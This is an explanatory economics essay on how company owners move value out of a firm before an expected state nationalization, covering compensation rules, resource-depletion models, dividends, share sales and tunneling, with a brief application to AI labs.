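# How firms take value out before an expected nationalization, and whether AI labs could do the same

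## What counts as taking value out before a takeover

Early extraction means taking value out of a company sooner than its owners would have if they had not expected a state takeover. Owners of oil fields, mines, plantations and banks have all had reason to consider it. Proposals for state control of AI companies now raise the possibility of early extraction at firms whose value lies largely in software and staff.

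In nearly every case, the owners still run the company and think the government may take it, but they do not know whether or when. In *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser (2010) treat the probability of seizure as rising with the firm's profits, because a richer firm is worth more to the government, while what the government loses by taking it (less efficient management, a worse reputation among investors, whatever it pays the owners) probably grows more slowly. No government announces the profit level at which it will act, and until it acts it has good reason to sound reassuring. The owners therefore have to estimate the seizure hazard, which is the probability per year that the takeover happens, given that it has not happened yet. They also have to estimate what the state would pay them. Owners who could count on full payment would have little reason to take value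 out early, but in Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser's view the payment rarely comes close to covering a firm's loss.

### Nationalization, expropriation and compensation

Nationalization is when the state takes ownership of a company or its main assets, with or without payment. Expropriation covers any forced taking of property by the state, including a partial one such as a compulsory transfer of shares. Not all lawyers use the words this way. UNCTAD's *Taking of Property* (2000), a guide to investment treaties from the United Nations' trade and development body, reserves "nationalization" for takings of a whole industry or of all foreign property, and "expropriation" for takings of single firms. It also describes the terminology as not "fully clear, consistent or established".

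An expropriation can be outright or gradual. In an outright one, the state takes title or officials physically take the property. In a gradual one, which lawyers call creeping expropriation, the owner keeps the title while taxes, regulations or forced contract changes steadily reduce the property's value or the owner's control. In *Sovereign Theft*, a history of seizures and debt defaults since 1929, Tomz and Wright (2008) count four kinds of act as expropriation, whether or not the government pays: taking ownership of a foreign firm, pressuring the foreign owners into selling, taking control without claiming ownership, and compelling the owners to accept substantial changes to a contract.

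When a government takes over a company in stages, it is unclear what counts as "before" the takeover. Suppose a government forces a new contract on a mining company and takes the mine itself three years later. Cash that left the company in between left before the nationalization but after the first expropriation, when the owners had more evidence about whether a nationalization was coming.

Not all state interference with investments is expropriation. According to UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a sequel to the earlier guide, a state owes investors no compensation for good-faith regulation, even if it causes them heavy losses, as long as the regulation serves a real public purpose, follows due process, does not discriminate and is proportionate.

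International law lets states take property, from their own citizens as well as from foreigners, if the taking serves a public purpose, doesn't discriminate, follows due process and is compensated. Most disputes have been about compensation. When Mexico took property from American owners, the US government demanded payment that was "prompt, adequate and effective". Newly independent states later held that they owed only "appropriate" compensation, and developing countries generally objected that a government short of foreign exchange might be unable to afford large-scale takings under the American standard. Many awards are now based on fair market value, though UNCTAD's 2012 paper suggests starting from that figure and adjusting it to the circumstances of the case.

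Owners' incentive to take value out early depends less on total compensation than on marginal compensation, which is the extra payment they receive for each extra dollar of value left in the firm. If the state pays market value on the day of the takeover, an owner who has removed a dollar receives about a dollar less in compensation. If the state pays a fixed sum or nothing, the owner keeps the dollar without losing any compensation.

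### Five channels, and who loses by each

Owners can take value out in five main ways.

- They can run down the productive base, which means producing fast while cutting exploration, maintenance or investment. An oil company pumps its existing wells hard and drills no new ones.
- They can pay cash out. The board declares a special dividend, a one-off payment to shareholders outside the normal schedule.
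- They can tunnel, moving value to the controlling owners through deals with other companies they own. A mine sells its ore below the market price to a trading house that belongs to the same family.
- They can sell their own shares. A founder sells half of a stake to an outside investor in a secondary sale, a sale of existing shares that brings the company no new money.
- They can move ownership, technology or people out of the state's reach. A manufacturer assigns its patents to a sister company abroad and transfers its engineers there.

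Asset stripping, the most common term in accusations, means selling or removing a firm's assets to benefit its owners or managers in a way that leaves the firm weaker. It may involve tunneling, or just an ordinary sale of machinery followed by a dividend.

Much tunneling is legal. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces the word to the Czech Republic, where people used it for the removal of assets from companies, as if through an underground tunnel, at the expense of minority shareholders. The paper uses it only for transfers to a controlling shareholder, which excludes bad management and jobs for relatives. In one of its cases, a Swiss company, Sarcem, held 51 percent of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker. The two minority owners complained that Sarcem made Marcilli export only through Sarcem, took too high a markup on the goods and paid for them late. An Italian court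 declined even to appoint an investigator, because it found Sarcem's influence consistent with the policy of the whole group.

*Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) compares a firm to a grove of apple trees that grow better together than apart. Insiders can steal some of this year's apples, some of the trees, or claims to ownership of the grove. If a state then takes over the grove, its loss depends on what they stole. If they took apples, the state gets fewer apples this year but still has all the trees. If they took trees, every later harvest is smaller, and the trees around the missing ones may also yield less. If they took ownership claims, the state loses nothing, but different people collect the compensation.

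Who loses depends on how the value is taken out. A dividend does not hurt minority owners, because all shareholders receive it in proportion to their holdings. It may hurt creditors, because the cash that backed their loans is gone, and it hurts the state unless the state lowers its payment to match. Tunneling hurts minority owners and creditors, and then the state. When owners run a firm down, the damage falls mostly on whoever holds it later. A share sale takes no money out of the company, so the state gets the same firm either way. The loss falls on the buyer who holds the shares at the takeover, although a buyer who paid a price low enough to reflect that risk made a fair bet.

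When technology or people leave before a takeover, the state's loss depends on whether it could have kept them. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility*, divide a foreign investment into capital, which a government can seize (plant, equipment, inventories), and managerial services, which it cannot (technical knowledge, organization, access to overseas markets). In their model, the managerial services disappear at seizure, so the owners don't need to move them early. But some know-how can stay in the country, since, as Tomz and Wright point out, a trained local workforce can keep running a project long after the foreign investor has left. Owners therefore gain most by moving things that are portable now and that the state could otherwise keep, such as technical documents or patents in the local company's name.

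Declining to invest does not count as early extraction, which concerns value already in the firm. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser argue that a threatened firm will invest less and choose projects with lower but steadier profits, and that a large one may build its refineries in safer countries. These choices hurt the host country, but they don't remove existing value from the firm. Skipped maintenance is a borderline case. It counts because the existing plant wears out faster than the owners would otherwise have allowed.

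### Telling early extraction from ordinary business

Companies pay dividends, sell divisions and abandon old wells all the time. Such a step counts as early extraction only if the owners knew of a threat of takeover, then changed their behavior, and had no better ordinary reason for the change.

It is often hard to date when a firm learned that a takeover was likely. A published bill or a party's election platform gives researchers a specific day, but rumors don't, and official reassurances make the timing even less clear. Researchers also need a baseline to show that the firm changed its behavior. If a company paid out four-fifths of its profits for ten years and still does so after a hostile government wins office, its payouts are not a reaction to that government. Nor can researchers assume that firms at risk will rush to extract, since they may do the opposite. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva,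 Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) found that the largest oil companies invested, produced and paid taxes about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones.

Prices, taxes and debt are the most common ordinary explanations for what looks like taking value out. Owners who expect a higher tax on dividends next year will pay themselves this year whether or not they expect nationalization, and a firm under pressure from its lenders sells assets because it has to. Prices are the biggest problem. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, built a database of seizures in the minerals sectors of developing countries and found that they went together with mineral price booms. He found no link to political or economic crises, except at independence. High prices also give owners a reason to mine faster, so a mine can speed up and then be seized without its owners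 having foreseen the seizure. It is fairer to compare that mine with similar mines that sold the same mineral at the same price and faced no threat of seizure.

Accusations from the government that seized a firm are weak evidence, partly because they can save it money. A tribunal that adjusts market value to the circumstances could award less if the former owners plundered the firm. UNCTAD's 2000 paper adds that a penal measure for breach of a criminal statute cannot give rise to a compensable taking, so a government that can present its seizure as a punishment may hope to pay nothing. Accusations can also help a government politically. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser observe that rulers sometimes stir up popular anger to justify a taking, and they call the justification for Mexico's 1938 seizure of foreign oil facilities "shady".

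A charge may still be true. A government that has just taken over a company has its books and may find real abuses in them. The former owners have as strong a motive to deny abuses as the government has to allege them, because they have a compensation claim to protect. Court findings made after hearing both sides, and production logs, maintenance budgets and board minutes from before the dispute, deserve more weight than either side's statements.

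### How rare seizures are

The usual count of expropriations comes from Kobrin (1980), *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (less developed countries). According to Paltseva and colleagues, Kobrin found that governments expropriated less than 5 percent of all foreign-owned firms in the developing world between 1960 and 1976, when expropriation was at its height. Spread evenly over the 17 years, that is at most about 0.3 percent a year. The rate is this low even though Kobrin used a broad definition, later adopted by Tomz and Wright, that includes coerced sales and forced contract changes. Investors were not scared off either, and foreign direct investment in these countries grew from $33 billion in 1967 to $71 billion in 1975.

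The share taken is higher when measured by value. Eaton and Gersovitz cite an estimate that governments took about 20 percent of the value of foreign investment in developing countries, without compensation, between 1956 and 1972. The gap is probably mainly because a count of firms gives a large copper company the same weight as a trading office, though the periods also don't match exactly. Both figures are uncertain. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it "virtually impossible" to obtain meaningful, complete figures on the value of what American investors had lost.

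The average of 0.3 percent a year also reflects few owners' actual risk, because a small number of governments carried out most seizures. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, studied 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985. One act can cover any number of firms in the same industry and country that lost their property in the same year. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in the 79 countries he studied, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or about 13 each, compared with fewer than one each for the rest. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. A foreign owner under one of those governments faced a risk far above the average and had some chance of anticipating it.

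Expropriations peaked in the 1970s. Minor (1994) found that they kept declining through 1992, though Tomz and Wright found a small new surge toward the end of their data, which runs to 2004. All these counts cover foreign firms, mostly in developing countries, so they don't provide a base rate for the expropriation of a domestic technology company in a rich country.

Owners can do a great deal to protect themselves even when seizures are rare. Eaton and Gersovitz consider the extreme case of investors with perfect foresight, who would always keep their investments below the level that tempts a government. No seizure would ever take place, but the threat would still distort the investors' decisions. A study that looks only at companies the state took will therefore miss owners who saw the threat, acted on it and kept their firms.

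## Why a threatened owner may extract faster, and when the opposite holds

Much of the economic theory about owners who fear a takeover concerns oil and minerals, where the owner decides how much to sell this year and how much to leave in the ground. The simplest models predict that a threatened owner will extract faster. But if extraction requires new spending on wells and equipment, the threat can slow it down.

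### Hotelling's rule

An owner who sells a barrel of oil today can invest the money, so keeping the barrel in the ground pays only if it will sell for more later. Harold Hotelling showed in 1931 that if extraction costs nothing and no single owner can affect the price, the price of an exhaustible resource must rise at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, owners would sell now, pushing today's price down until waiting became worthwhile again. If it rose faster, they would hold oil back, and today's price would go up. Where extraction is costly, the rule applies to the profit on the last barrel instead of the price.

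Actual prices have not followed the basic rule closely. Gaudet, in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, uses extraction costs, the durability of the resource, market structure and uncertainty to help explain the gap. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting whether a threat will speed up or slow down extraction than for forecasting the price of oil in ten years.

### Adding the threat of seizure

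Ngo Van Long added possible nationalization to this problem in 1975, and *Fiscal Regime Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Exhaustible Resource Depletion* (Khadr, 1987) summarizes his result. Long's firm does not know when the government might nationalize it without adequate compensation, but it assigns a probability to each possible date. It extracts more at the start than a firm that is certain to keep its property. If there is a price so high that buyers stop buying, it also exhausts its reserves sooner.

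An owner who risks seizure without compensation extracts sooner, because the risk makes later sales worth less. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent a year and the seizure hazard is 10 percent. An owner who leaves a barrel in the ground for a year has roughly a one in ten chance of losing it. For waiting to be worthwhile, the price has to rise by about 15 percent a year, instead of 5, for as long as the seizure has not happened. In general, the owner discounts future income at r + h, where r is the interest rate and h is the seizure hazard.

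A two-period example shows how large the effect can be. Many small owners together hold 100 units of oil, which cost nothing to extract. In each period the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, and interest between the periods is 5 percent. If the owners sell q units in the first period, at a price of 100 − q, they sell the other 100 − q in the second, at a price of q. With no threat, Hotelling's rule requires 100 − q = q/1.05, so q is 51.2.

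Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the state takes the remaining oil before the second period and pays nothing. The owner has only a 70 percent chance of being able to sell a unit left in the ground, so the condition becomes 100 − q = 0.7q/1.05, and q rises to 60. If the state instead pays half the market value of the oil it takes, a unit left in the ground is worth 85 percent of its price to the owner on average, and q is 55.3.

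| Threat | Sold in period 1 | Price in period 1 | Left for period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| 30 percent chance, half the value paid | 55.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| 30 percent chance, nothing paid | 60.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

In the last row, the price rises by 50 percent between the periods rather than the 35 percent given by r + h, because that sum is exact only when the periods are very short. For two periods, *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) gives the required price rise as (r + hτ)/(1 − hτ), where τ is the share of the value the owner loses in a seizure.

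The middle row assumes that the state pays for each unit it finds, so marginal compensation is 50 cents per dollar. If the state paid a fixed sum instead, marginal compensation would be zero, and the owners would still sell 60 in the first period, however large the sum. If it paid full market value for every unit, they would go back to selling 51.2.

The example also depends on everyone facing the same threat. As the owners sell more, the price falls, which stops them from selling everything at once. A single threatened owner in a large and otherwise safe world market could sell more without lowering the price. The world price would rise at the rate of interest, which is too little to compensate that owner for the risk, so the owner would want to sell everything immediately. In practice, the number of wells and pumps would limit how fast the owner could sell. At the other extreme, an owner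 who controlled the whole market in the example would sell 50 units in each period with or without the threat, because selling more than 50 in one period reduces total revenue.

Van der Ploeg's main model covers many years and treats the seizure as a permanent tax on oil revenue that a new government might impose at any time. With 4 percent interest, a seizure hazard of 10 percent and a tax that takes 40 percent of revenue, the owner extracts about 13 percent of the remaining reserves each year, compared with 8 percent without the threat. The threat also reduces the expected value of the field by about a fifth. Because faster extraction depletes the field sooner, output falls below what it would have been without the threat if the tax has not come after about ten years. Low output at a field whose owner has long felt threatened is therefore consistent with faster extraction in earlier years.

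### When the threat slows extraction

The two-period example leaves out the cost of extracting the oil. Suppose an undeveloped field needs $100 million of wells and pipelines now and would then bring in $60 million at the end of each of the next two years. At 5 percent interest, those receipts are worth $112 million today, so the investment pays. If there is a 30 percent chance each year of seizure without compensation, they are worth only $67 million, and the owner leaves the oil in the ground. Even a chance of just over 7 percent a year would stop the project.

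Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, put both effects into one model. An oil company in the model needs known reserves, labor and specialized equipment, such as pumps and pipelines, that has no other use and must be bought one period before producing. The current threat raises output because oil left in the ground is worth less to the company, but the previous year's threat lowers output because the company bought less equipment then, so each barrel now costs more to extract. When a threat appears suddenly, only the first effect operates and output jumps. If the threat persists, the company keeps less equipment for each barrel of reserves, and output may fall.

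Bohn and Deacon conclude that the threat of losing ownership lowers the long-run rate of extraction if extraction is highly capital intensive, and raises it otherwise. Cutting down a forest takes mostly labor, so they expect insecure owners to cut trees earlier and replant less. Oil, by contrast, requires a large investment before production starts. Their estimates fit this pattern, since forest cover was lower and oil extraction was slower where ownership was less secure.

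A threat of seizure acts like a higher discount rate, which economists had generally assumed leads owners to use up a resource faster. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that the effect of a higher rate depends on the size of the stock and on how much capital it takes to extract the resource and to produce a substitute for it. The effect of a seizure threat is therefore ambiguous too. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, distinguishes the anticonservation effect, in which the lower value of the remaining stock speeds extraction, from the disinvestment effect, in which the higher cost of capital slows it.

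The age of a field matters for the same reason. The threat mainly speeds up pumping at a mature field, where the owner has already paid for the wells, but mainly delays development at an undeveloped one, where nearly all the spending lies ahead. A company with both kinds of field may deplete its old fields faster than it develops new ones, and its total output could rise or fall.

The threat usually reduces exploration too. In van der Ploeg's model, the owner pays for exploration at the start, and a higher hazard lowers the expected reward, so the owner explores less and finds less oil. In Bohn and Deacon's model, the threat lowers the value of oil a company has found, which discourages drilling, but it also lowers the value of leaving undiscovered oil for later, which encourages drilling. They conjecture that the first effect is stronger.

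### Known dates and random dates

Long's owner does not know when the seizure will come, but sometimes owners do, for example because a law sets the date. With van der Ploeg's interest rate and demand curve, but no compensation from the state, an owner who faces no threat extracts 8 percent of reserves a year. If the owner knew that the state would take the field in exactly ten years, extraction would start at about 14.5 percent a year, and the field would be empty on the day. If the state might come at any time, with a hazard of 10 percent a year, the average wait would also be ten years, but extraction would start at 28 percent. Extraction starts faster when the date is random because the owner could lose the remaining oil at any time, and so cannot safely spread sales over the ten years.

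If the state announces the date of nationalization and pays nothing, it gets an empty field. If it nationalizes at a random time, an average of about 26 percent of the oil is left, compared with 56 percent if the owner had extracted at the pace it would have chosen without the threat.

Van der Ploeg concludes that the risk of confiscation, not confiscation itself, causes the inefficiency. This is right about a confiscation that has already happened, because whoever then owns the oil has no further reason to hurry. It doesn't hold when the state announces a confiscation in advance, because the owner will try to sell all the oil before it happens.

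An uncertain date also does not always speed up early extraction more than a known one. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) studied a resource that a new technology will replace. They found that in many circumstances uncertainty about the arrival date speeds up early depletion if the stock is small and slows it if the stock is large. Khadr explains that when the stock is large, an early arrival brings little gain but a late one hurts, so it makes sense to keep more in reserve. The result may not fully apply to a seizure, because the owner still holds the resource after a new technology arrives.

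Some owners expect to get their property back. When van der Ploeg assumes the confiscating government can also lose power, with the same 10 percent hazard as the government before it, the owner extracts less aggressively than if the loss were permanent. The expected value of the field rises from 27.9 to 30.7, compared with 35.4 when there is no threat.

### When the owner can influence the risk

Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser's view that richer firms are more likely to lose their property suggests that owners can influence the hazard, which this section has so far treated as outside their control. Rodriguez Acosta (2018) models such an owner in *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation*. In this model, a friendly government may lose power to a hostile one at any time. The hostile government seizes the field only if the remaining oil is worth more than the cost of seizing it,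 which includes the trouble of overcoming a legislature or a constitution. The field is therefore safe once the owner has pumped it down to a certain level.

The owner races toward that level, extracting faster than under a fixed hazard and taking a growing share of the remaining reserves as the safe level gets closer. Once the field is safe, extraction drops back to the ordinary pace. Slightly better legal protection makes extraction faster because it brings the safe level closer. Only an improvement large enough to make the present stock safe removes the reason to hurry. The owner gains from better protection in either case.

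Rodriguez Acosta then adds the cost of installing extraction capacity. If legal protection is weak, the owner installs too much capacity in order to empty the field quickly. If protection is fairly strong, the owner may install too little, so that a government that seized the field could sell the oil only slowly and would not find the seizure worthwhile. This works only if the government would find it hard or expensive to add capacity itself. Output is also low in Bohn and Deacon's model, but there the company invests little because it may lose the investment.

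The result can also change when several firms draw on the same pool, as they often do. Each extracts too fast because its rivals will take whatever it leaves. In *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012) consider a government that may expropriate some of the firms, none of which knows whether it will be among them. They show that a higher risk of expropriation may lead all the firms to extract less now, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. This is probably because a firm that survives will share the pool with fewer rivals, so the oil it leaves behind is worth more to it.

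### Whether the money is safer than the oil

Selling early helps only if the owner can keep the proceeds. Kai Konrad, Trond Olsen and Ronnie Schöb made this point in a 1994 paper on the role of Swiss bank accounts. According to van der Ploeg, they found that an owner whose other assets are just as unsafe as the resource saves too little but extracts at the efficient pace.

Suppose that in the two-period example, a state that seized the oil would also seize the owners' bank balances. An owner who wanted to save the money from a first-period sale would then face the same 30 percent chance of losing it, so selling early would give no protection and first-period extraction would return to 51.2. If the owner could keep the money in a foreign account out of the state's reach, extraction would rise back to 60. Similarly, a ruler who controls an oil field and fears losing power will find fast extraction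 much more attractive if they can bank the proceeds abroad. A company gains little by pumping faster unless the cash then leaves the company, or at least the country.

### What the models assume and omit

Most of these results come from very simple models. Van der Ploeg assumes that extraction costs nothing and that a 1% price rise reduces demand by the same percentage at every price, and calls both assumptions "bold". Khadr's model also assumes a fixed stock and no extraction costs, and it omits exploration and investment. Khadr warns that these omissions will generally change the predictions, and that the net effect of a nationalization risk is indeterminate once the model includes investment.

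The models also assume that owners have a clear idea of the hazard, which real owners rarely have, and most assume that owners care only about average returns. Khadr allows for owners who dislike risk and finds that uncertainty about future taxes still mostly speeds up depletion. There are important exceptions. For example, a field that tends to do well when the owner's other investments do badly works as a kind of insurance, which gives the owner a reason to keep more oil in the ground.

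The government does very little in these models. In van der Ploeg's main model and in Bohn and Deacon's, nothing the owner does affects the chance of a seizure. In Rodriguez Acosta's, emptying the field lowers that chance. A real government that saw a company emptying its fields might seize them sooner, deduct the value of the missing oil from the compensation, or prosecute the managers. Each response would weaken the case for extracting early, and an earlier seizure would also give the owner less time to do it.

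Every economic model here concerns something that its owner can sell only once. A threat can shift oil sales from one year to another because a barrel sold this year cannot be sold again next year. But a company that sells access to an AI model this year can sell access to the same model next year, so an AI lab's owners could not take out the company's value simply by selling more of its product. They would still discount future income at r + h, so a threat would make them less willing to pay for data centers and new models that take years to earn back their cost.

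## When paying out, selling shares or diverting assets beats waiting

Cash is simpler for a company's owners to deal with than oil. They don't have to drill for it or sell it, so they only have to decide whether to leave it in the company or take it out.

### A dollar inside the firm

Consider one dollar in the company's bank account. Let p be the probability that the state takes the company before the owners can next act, and let c be the marginal compensation, so c = 0.5 means the state pays 50 cents for each dollar it finds. The excess return, e, is how much more the dollar earns inside the company than the owners could earn with it elsewhere. The cost of taking the dollar out is k.

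A dollar left in the company grows to 1 + e. The owners keep all of it if there is no seizure and a fraction c of it if there is one. Owners who care only about average returns will therefore leave the dollar in if

(1 + e)(1 − p(1 − c)) > 1 − k.

The table shows three cases, each with a 20 percent chance of seizure and a 15-cent cost to take the dollar out. The last column gives the chance of seizure above which the owners would do better to pay out than to wait.

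| Marginal compensation (c) | Excess return (e) | Value if left in | Value if taken out | Better choice | Pay out if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.90 | $0.85 | Keep | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | $0.80 | $0.85 | Pay out | 15% |
| 0 | 0.3 | $1.04 | $0.85 | Keep | 35% |

Compensation and fast growth both give owners a reason to leave money in a threatened company, but growth is the weaker reason when a takeover is close. When seizure is certain and the state pays nothing, a dollar left in the company is lost, even if it was growing fast. If the state instead pays 90 cents on the dollar, the owners still do better to leave the money in.

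Growth is also a reason to keep only the money that the company can put to use. If a company earns 30 percent on new factories but nothing extra on cash it has no plans for, its owners should pay out the spare cash and keep building factories.

The result in the top row depends on what k includes. If the owners would pay the same tax on a dividend in any year, that tax is not a cost of taking the money early. Suppose all 15 cents were such tax, and the owners would pay it on compensation too. Then k would be zero, and the owners would pay out because they would compare 90 cents from waiting with a full dollar from paying out. Only losses caused by paying out early belong in k, such as extra tax from a temporarily high rate, a penalty for breaking a loan agreement, or the risk that a large dividend provokes the government into acting sooner.

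Owners need a higher expected value to put new money into a company than to leave existing money there. In *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, Shotts (2015) models a firm that decides whether to invest before the government decides whether to expropriate. An owner who has not yet invested pays nothing to keep a dollar out of the company, so will put it in only if it would be worth more than a dollar there. With half compensation and no excess return, it would be worth 90 cents, so the owner would not add it, but would leave in a dollar that was already there.

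### How the valuation date and formula set marginal compensation

On paper, American law puts c close to one. *Uncompensated Takings*, a law review article, cites a long line of Supreme Court cases that require the government to pay "a full and exact equivalent" for property it seizes. But c is close to one only if officials value the company as it stands on the day they take it.

An earlier valuation date can reduce c to zero, as it did when Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. The European Court of Human Rights described the terms in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), its ruling on complaints from former owners. The state paid the average share price over the six months ending February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought the Labour Party to power with nationalization in its manifesto. Nearly all the companies lacked a quoted share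 price, so for those the two sides negotiated over what the price would have been.

The government chose this period partly because the prospect of nationalization would have distorted later prices. The choice protected owners against any fall in price that the threat caused. But profits a company earned after February 1974 could not raise the payment, and losses could not lower it unless the company went bankrupt. The government dropped one insolvent shipbuilder, Drypool, from the bill rather than pay its shareholders the old price.

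John G. Kincaid & Company, a maker of marine diesel engines, shows what this could cost. Its pre-tax profits rose from £387,000 in 1973 to £1.74 million in 1975, and its net assets grew by about £2.3 million between the end of 1973 and the takeover. None of that growth counted toward compensation. The former holders of its ordinary shares received £3.81 million. Sir William Lithgow, the largest shareholder, told the court that the company had held £5.06 million in cash, though that figure doesn't subtract what the company owed. In a House of Lords (1986) debate, Lord Harris of High Cross named Kincaid and two other companies that received less than the cash in their accounts.

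Kincaid's owners had good reason to pay the cash out. Lithgow said it was more than the company needed, so it probably earned little excess return, and keeping it in the company would not have raised their compensation. But government limits on dividends stopped them, and Lithgow estimated that these limits had kept £1.95 million in the company. The nationalization law also penalized large dividends and unusual transfers. The European Court of Human Rights found that all the companies in the case kept operating as normal commercial businesses until the takeover. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of what owners would do if the law left them free to act.

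Whether owners gain by taking value out depends on the valuation formula as well as the date. For most of the profitable companies, the British government's accountants multiplied yearly earnings by a ratio taken from similar listed companies. Suppose the ratio is 8. A million pounds in the bank that earns 5 percent adds £50,000 to earnings and £400,000 to the valuation, so c is 0.4. The same million in machinery that earns 20 percent adds £1.6 million to the valuation. Under this formula, owners gain by paying out idle cash even if the valuation date is the day of the takeover, but they lose by selling good machines. A formula based on book value instead rewards owners for selling assets worth more than their book value. If a building is on the books at £1 million and would sell for £3 million, the owners can sell it, pay out the proceeds and lose only £1 million in compensation.

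Economists have also asked whether full compensation leads owners to keep too much money invested. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) study land that the government may take for a public project. They find that if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use the land, paying nothing is efficient but paying in full is not. An owner who is sure of full payment will build a house even where a road is planned, and the investment will be wasted when the house is demolished. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, replies that the compensation rule does not affect investment in a model where landowners authorize how much land the government acquires. Neither model fits nationalization well. A state that takes over a factory normally keeps it running, so the investment isn't wasted, and the factory's owners do not decide how much the state takes.

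### Selling shares instead

Owners who sell their shares before the takeover pass the risk to a buyer, who will want a discount for it. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with no threat, and everyone expects a 20 percent chance of seizure without payment. The share would sell for about $80, which is also what it is worth on average to an owner who keeps it, so the seller gains nothing.

Vosper, a listed British company, shows how large such a discount can be. On June 30, 1977, the day before the state took its shipbuilding and ship-repair subsidiaries, Vosper's market value was £5.8 million. The subsidiaries had made £5.5 million before tax in 1976 alone. Investors were apparently valuing the company at roughly what they expected the state to pay, so shareholders who sold that day did not escape the effect of the nationalization. According to Lord Harris, the state paid £5.3 million.

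Buyers of whole companies seem to reduce their offers too. In *Corporate governance and state expropriation risk*, Col and Errunza studied cross-border acquisitions between 1989 and 2009 and found that buyers paid significantly lower premiums for companies at some risk of state expropriation. Countries where the state takes property often have other problems, such as weak courts, so the threat of seizure may not explain the whole difference.

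Selling shares can still make sense when the seller thinks seizure is more likely than buyers do. A seller who sees a 40 percent chance of losing a $100 share values it at $60 and gains by selling it for $80. Selling can also make sense when the seller is less able to bear the risk. Suppose a founder has $100 million in shares and $10 million elsewhere, and values each doubling of wealth equally. If there is a 20 percent chance of losing all the shares, the founder would accept as little as about $58 million for them. A large fund that holds hundreds of companies might pay close to $80 million. Both gain at any price in between, even if they have the same expectations of the government.

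Or the seller may know something that buyers don't, perhaps from private talks with officials. Buyers know this is possible, so a sudden large sale by a founder may push the price down. But the sale is poor evidence that the founder foresaw a takeover, because people also sell to spread their risks, and even the threat of a takeover strengthens that motive.

Share sales can make it harder for a government to change its compensation terms later. In 1980 a new British government said it considered the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies. It kept them anyway, arguing that a change would be unjust to the many people who had sold their shares on the old terms. Lord Harris said that Sir Nicholas Goodison, the chairman of the Stock Exchange, rejected this argument because people can only trade on the information and expectations they have at the time.

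A share sale leaves the company's money in place, but it can make the seller more likely to divert that money afterward. Suppose a founder sells half of a 60 percent stake and keeps control through special voting shares. The founder now receives 30 cents of each dollar the company pays in dividends, instead of 60, but could still get the whole dollar by moving it to another company the founder owns.

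### When insiders also take from other investors

Tunneling pays best for an owner who controls a company but holds only part of it. For an owner with 51 percent who faces a 20 percent chance of seizure without compensation, a dollar left in the company is worth 41 cents. Paying it out as a dividend, at a cost of 15 cents, gives the owner 43 cents. If the owner tunnels it out and loses 40 cents in the process, the owner keeps the other 60 cents because the other shareholders get none of it.

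Even without the threat, the dollar left in would be worth 51 cents, so tunneling would still pay. The law and the need to raise money from other investors again normally restrain controlling owners. The threat of seizure weakens the second restraint, because a company that is about to belong to the state no longer needs a good reputation with investors. As a seizure nears, deals with the owners' other companies should increase, mostly at firms where such deals were already common.

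The law restrains controlling shareholders more in some countries than in others. Johnson and colleagues describe a French family, the Peronnets, who controlled a company with an outside minority shareholder. The family set up its own second company, which built a warehouse and leased it to the first. The minority shareholder sued and lost because the court found that the deal had a legitimate business purpose. In a Belgian case, minority shareholders complained that a parent company, Flambo, had withdrawn a large sum from its subsidiary Barro without repaying it and had diverted an important contract to itself. The court barred further transfers unless a court reviewed them, but ordered no remedy for the past ones. Johnson and colleagues expect American and British courts to be stricter because they ask whether such a deal was fair to the minority.

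Controlling owners can also enlarge their share of the company without removing anything from it, for example by issuing cheap new shares to themselves or by forcing out small shareholders. Volkswagen bought out a small shareholder in its subsidiary Audi at 145 marks a share, and two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for its Audi stock. Enlarging their share before a nationalization makes sense if the owners expect good total compensation, because they will receive a larger part of it. Draining the company's assets makes sense if marginal compensation is low, meaning that assets left in the company would add little to the payment.

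Looting goes further, because the looter is willing to wreck the company. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) explain the collapse of many American savings and loan associations (banks that specialized in home loans) in the 1980s. The government guarantees such a bank's debts. If the most the owners can pay themselves is less than the bank is really worth, they run it well. But if a healthy bank is worth $10 million and lax accounting rules let its owners pay themselves $15 million, they would choose to bankrupt it. They would borrow, pay themselves the $15 million and leave the government with the unpaid debts.

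Once the owners have decided to loot, future earnings are worth nothing to them, and they will make even terrible investments that raise M. Akerlof and Romer point out that many of the failed banks had not even asked borrowers to fill out loan applications. Owners who were merely gambling on risky loans would have wanted some of the loans to succeed. The largest abuses took place at banks whose owners tightly controlled the managers. Managers at banks with widely dispersed ownership looted less because they wanted to keep their jobs.

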